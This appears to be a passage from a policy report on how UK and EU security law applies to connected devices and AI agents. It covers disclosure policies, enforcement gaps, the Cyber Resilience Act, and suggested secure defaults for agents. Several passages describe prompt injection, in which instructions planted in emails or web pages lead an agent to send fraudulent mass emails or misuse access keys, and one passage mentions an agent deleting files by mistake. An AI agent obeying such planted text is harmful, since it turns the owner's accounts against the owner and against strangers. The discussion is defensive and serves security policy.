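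A maker can have a policy for reporting security flaws that does little in practice. The web address that Tefal's product manuals gave for reporting flaws no longer worked. Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, met the recommended response times for only 11% of the reports it received through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports for companies. Some makers put their new policies in the legal section of their websites, where a researcher might never look.

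Xiongmai, the company that recalled cameras after the attack on Dyn, now has a policy with response times. Hikvision and Dahua also have policies, but without response times. These policies are an improvement on 2016, but they are little evidence of how secure the companies' cameras are. Only 33% of makers of home security products, where policies might matter most, had one, compared with over 81% of makers of Wi-Fi and networking equipment.

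### The gap between shops and marketplaces

Panesar and colleagues also checked the makers of popular devices at large retailers, usually 15 makers at each.

| UK retailer | Makers with a policy, 2024 | Makers with a policy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Currys | 10 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| John Lewis | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Argos | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Smyths Toys | 2 of 5 | 5 of 6 |
| Tesco | 9 of 10 | 11 of 15 |
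| Amazon UK | 7 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

The samples are small, but if Amazon UK and Currys drew their makers from the same pool, a gap this wide would appear by chance only about once in 60 comparisons. The gap is also plausible because Currys chooses what it stocks and has a duty to check that its products comply, while Amazon also hosts outside sellers. Amazon's improvement is harder to interpret because the researchers changed how they sampled the site.

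The comparison between countries is weaker evidence that the UK law worked. The share of makers with a policy rose from 73% to 86% in the British shops, but it rose more in the American shops, from 45% to 78%, although the United States has no national law like the UK's. Perhaps makers that wrote a policy for Britain published it for everyone. Much of the American rise could also be due to changes in the sample, since the number of makers in it fell from 64 to 45.

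DSIT found that 88% of 416 brands sold through marketplaces, while 45% sold through other companies' physical shops. Some marketplace sellers are hard to identify. On Walmart's website, Panesar and colleagues found an unbranded vehicle tracker, which could collect very sensitive data. They also found a connected device from Teewix, a brand whose own website sold trousers. The device later disappeared from Walmart's site, and the Teewix website stopped working.

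Fines, like brand names, influence only sellers with something to lose. Suppose two companies each sell 20,000 units a year and complying costs 50p a unit, so each would save £10,000 a year by breaking the law. One is a well-known brand facing a £1 million fine, so it should comply if it has more than a 1% chance of paying it. The other is an overseas seller that may lose only £5,000 of stock when a marketplace removes its listing, so it would save money by breaking the law even if it were certain to be caught.

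### Two years without a published penalty

OPSS says it publishes the compliance, stop and recall notices that it serves. It has released lists of its enforcement actions for each half-year from April 2024 to March 2026, and none of the four includes an action under the product security law. (OPSS sometimes adds cases later.)

The regulator, OPSS, took action on other products. Its records show that a court fined the yacht maker Sunseeker £240,000 over timber imports in November 2024. A year later, OPSS ordered two sellers based in China to withdraw unsafe toys, and the marketplaces, AliExpress and OnBuy, removed the listings. If action against sellers of insecure cameras worked the same way, listings would be removed one at a time.

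OPSS did assess over 100 connected products in 2025–26, check more than 200 disclosure policies and advise businesses on how to comply. It said this work was building evidence for future enforcement, and it encouraged makers to fix the problems it found. But it hasn't published the share of products that failed, which would have been the most useful number. A gentle start is reasonable for a new law, but after two years makers have little reason to expect a fine.

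OPSS's checks on safety glass show why inspections matter when manufacturers certify their own products. It made unannounced visits to 28 British manufacturers of heat-treated safety glass, who must declare how their glass performs. At first, none could supply a declaration that met the rules. OPSS banned the supply of some products and warned most of the companies about their future conduct. By the time it published its findings, the manufacturers had completed 88% of the corrections it required. The documents for connected devices may be in better shape, but reading them isn't enough to find out.

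### What a password rule leaves untouched

A password rule doesn't protect against software flaws, which caused Mirai's November 2016 peak, or against harmful software that someone has installed on purpose. On a plain reading, the UK's rule regulates the passwords a product has but doesn't require one for every means of access, such as the debugging tool that Kimwolf used.

The rule also excludes cryptographic keys and the access keys that programs use to identify themselves to online services. These exclusions matter little for a camera's login page but would be serious for an AI agent, because someone who obtained such keys could get into the owner's accounts and run up bills with the model provider.

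Old devices also limit the law's effect. If cameras last eight years and owners replace an eighth of them each year, only about a third of the cameras in use at the end of 2026 will have been sold since the UK law began. The rest still have whatever passwords they came with. Attackers can also use devices in any country, so a law that improves only British cameras gives British websites little protection. The law would help more if makers used the same safer design everywhere, but Kumar and colleagues found that the security of a single maker's devices can differ between regions.

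For these reasons, researchers can't tell from compliance rates whether fewer devices are joining botnets. The government's first review of the regulations isn't due until April 2029. Researchers could look for an effect sooner by comparing infections per unit sold, as with Singapore's labels. They would compare models released before and after April 2024, both in the UK and in countries without a similar law. A fall only in infections from password guessing would be especially convincing, since the law should have little effect on other kinds of attack.

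### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act goes much further than the UK law. According to *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, a guide by the law firm CMS, it covers any software or hardware product and the remote processing the product depends on. The Act entered into force in December 2024 and applies in full from 11 December 2027.

Makers will have to assess the security risks of each product and design it accordingly. Where relevant to those risks, the product must:

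- have no known exploitable flaws when it goes on sale
- come with secure default settings
- install security updates automatically, unless the user opts out
- protect stored data and keep a record of security events
- limit the harm it can do to other devices and networks

Makers must also fix flaws promptly and supply free security updates for at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

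These duties cover much of what the UK law leaves out. An open debugging tool is unlikely to count as a secure default setting, and the last item on the list addresses harm to strangers. But broad duties are harder to check. An inspector can find out in minutes whether two cameras share a password, whereas what counts as "secure default settings" depends on the product and on technical standards. Most makers will assess their own products, though the Act sets stricter procedures for categories it treats as more important.

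Panesar and colleagues criticised a draft standard for handling security flaws because it would let makers receive reports through an ordinary customer service address, which has worked badly in the past. The draft also makes some duties apply only "where appropriate", which lets the maker decide when they apply. A weak standard could allow makers to meet a demanding law with paperwork alone.

One part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the timetable:

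| Deadline | What the maker sends |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the problem | Early warning |
| 72 hours after learning of it | General information and a first assessment |
| 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Final report on a flaw |
| One month after the 72-hour notice | Final report on a severe incident |

Makers send one report through an online platform, which was live by mid-September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). The platform passes the report to the security response teams of the countries where the product is on sale. A later EU regulation defines the exceptional circumstances in which those teams can delay sharing a report.

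The reporting duty should reveal some attacks that makers would rather keep quiet, but it doesn't cover every flaw. A researcher found eight critical flaws in OpenClaw in a single day, and these would have required no report unless attackers were using them or they had led to a severe incident. The reports also go to authorities rather than the public, so buyers may not learn which products have the worst record.

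### Which agents the law reaches

The Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, but national authorities will probably use it as their reference point, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. How the Act applies to AI agents depends largely on how the company supplies the software.

| Product | UK law | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sold as a program for a laptop | No | Yes |
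| Agent used only through a website | No | Probably not |
| Hosted agent with its own phone app | No | Yes, including the maker's servers that the app needs |
| Open-source agent given away by volunteers | No | Mostly not |
| The same agent, sold by a company under its own name | No | Yes |
| Talking toy | Yes | Yes, including the maker's servers that the toy needs |

The UK law covers devices and the software that goes with them, but not separate programs. It also exempts laptops and desktop computers, except those designed only for children under 14. It therefore covers neither OpenClaw nor a Mac mini running it.

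The EU treats the downloaded program as a product in its own right, and a zero price doesn't automatically exempt it. For example, a company that gives an agent away to sell a paid version is still engaged in a commercial activity. With the website version, the customer receives only a service. Another EU security law, NIS2, covers some online services, but it doesn't apply to many small developers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the guidance leaves possible overlaps between NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act unresolved.

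Two email assistants might use the same model and have the same access to a customer's inbox, but only the one with an app would have to meet the Act's requirements. A developer could avoid those requirements by dropping the app, even though a flaw on a company's own server can expose every customer, as Bondu's did.

An organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use can count as a "steward". Stewards have lighter duties, such as maintaining a security policy and, if they are involved in development, reporting exploited flaws. Authorities can't fine them. The foundation behind OpenClaw may qualify. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains that the guidance doesn't clearly exempt organisations that provide only incidental support, which might discourage some companies from helping.

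The most important gap in these laws is probably the rented AI model. A toy maker is responsible for servers that it designs or that others develop for it. A general-purpose model from OpenAI or Google serves thousands of customers and probably doesn't count as part of the toy. The toy maker would still have to consider the risks of relying on the model, but that puts the duty on the toy maker and not on the model's provider. Laufer and colleagues found that a weak minimum can reduce safety in this situation.

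It is also unclear how the ban on known exploitable flaws applies to prompt injection, a known problem with no reliable fix. A literal reading would keep nearly every agent off the market. Authorities are more likely to ask whether the developer limited the damage that planted instructions could do, because the Act bases its requirements on a risk assessment.

Switching an agent to a new model might create further duties. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that a substantial modification can bring a product under the Act's requirements. This matters for products that go on sale before December 2027, which are otherwise exempt from the design rules. A new model that made an agent easier to manipulate might well count as a substantial modification, but a routine security fix normally wouldn't.

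The EU's AI Act adds little security for cheap agents. Its security duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, which include systems that screen job applicants but not most email assistants. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must also protect them against threats such as theft, but this doesn't stop a stranger from taking control of an agent built on one of those models by sending it an email.

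These security rules also all leave out much of what an agent itself does, such as deleting the wrong folder by mistake. A law setting minimum standards could limit the damage by requiring backups or confirmation.

### Secure defaults for an agent

The UK took its three duties from the 13 areas of good practice for connected devices in the European standard ETSI EN 303 645. Several of these areas, along with the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, translate fairly directly into settings for an agent. The settings in the right-hand column are suggestions, not the text of any law.

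| Rule for devices | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| No shared default password | The control panel refuses outside connections until the owner sets a strong login |
| Few ways in | The agent starts in a sandbox, with access to one folder and no accounts |
| Safe storage of secrets | The program encrypts passwords and access keys |
| Software updates | Security fixes install automatically, and the developer publishes an end date |
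| Records of security events | A log shows what the agent read and did, and the agent can't erase it |
| Limits on harm to other networks | The agent can contact only a limited number of new people a day |
| Checks on incoming data | The agent treats text from web pages and emails as information, not as orders |

An inspector could check most of these settings without running thousands of tests. The last row is the exception, because a device can reject a badly formed command, but an agent has to read ordinary sentences and may obey one that an attacker wrote. Restricting what the agent can do after it has been fooled is more useful against that risk.

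Good defaults alone wouldn't be enough, since many OpenClaw owners opened a control panel that was closed by default, some of them through installation scripts. A rule should therefore also apply to companies that sell ready-made installations, and the program should refuse an unsafe setup, not just display a warning. Owners who need full access could still switch it on, one permission at a time. But they will click "yes" without reading if the agent asks too often, so it should ask only before actions like payments and permanent deletion.

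The limit on new contacts mainly protects strangers, so it deserves more attention than buyers would give it. Suppose that planted instructions to send 10,000 fraudulent emails a day spread to 50,000 agents. Together the agents would send 500 million emails a day, but limiting each agent to 50 new contacts a day would cut that to 2.5 million. Few ordinary owners would notice the limit. An attacker who had taken over the whole computer could remove it, so email providers would need a similar limit.

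Developers also need to plan for the end of automatic updates. They could design an agent to lose its access to email and payments when security support ends, unless the owner chooses to restore it. Owners would dislike this, and a company might abuse it to force people to buy a new version. A long minimum support period would reduce that temptation. If a free agent's developers abandon it, a built-in expiry date may be the only protection that still works without anyone's attention.
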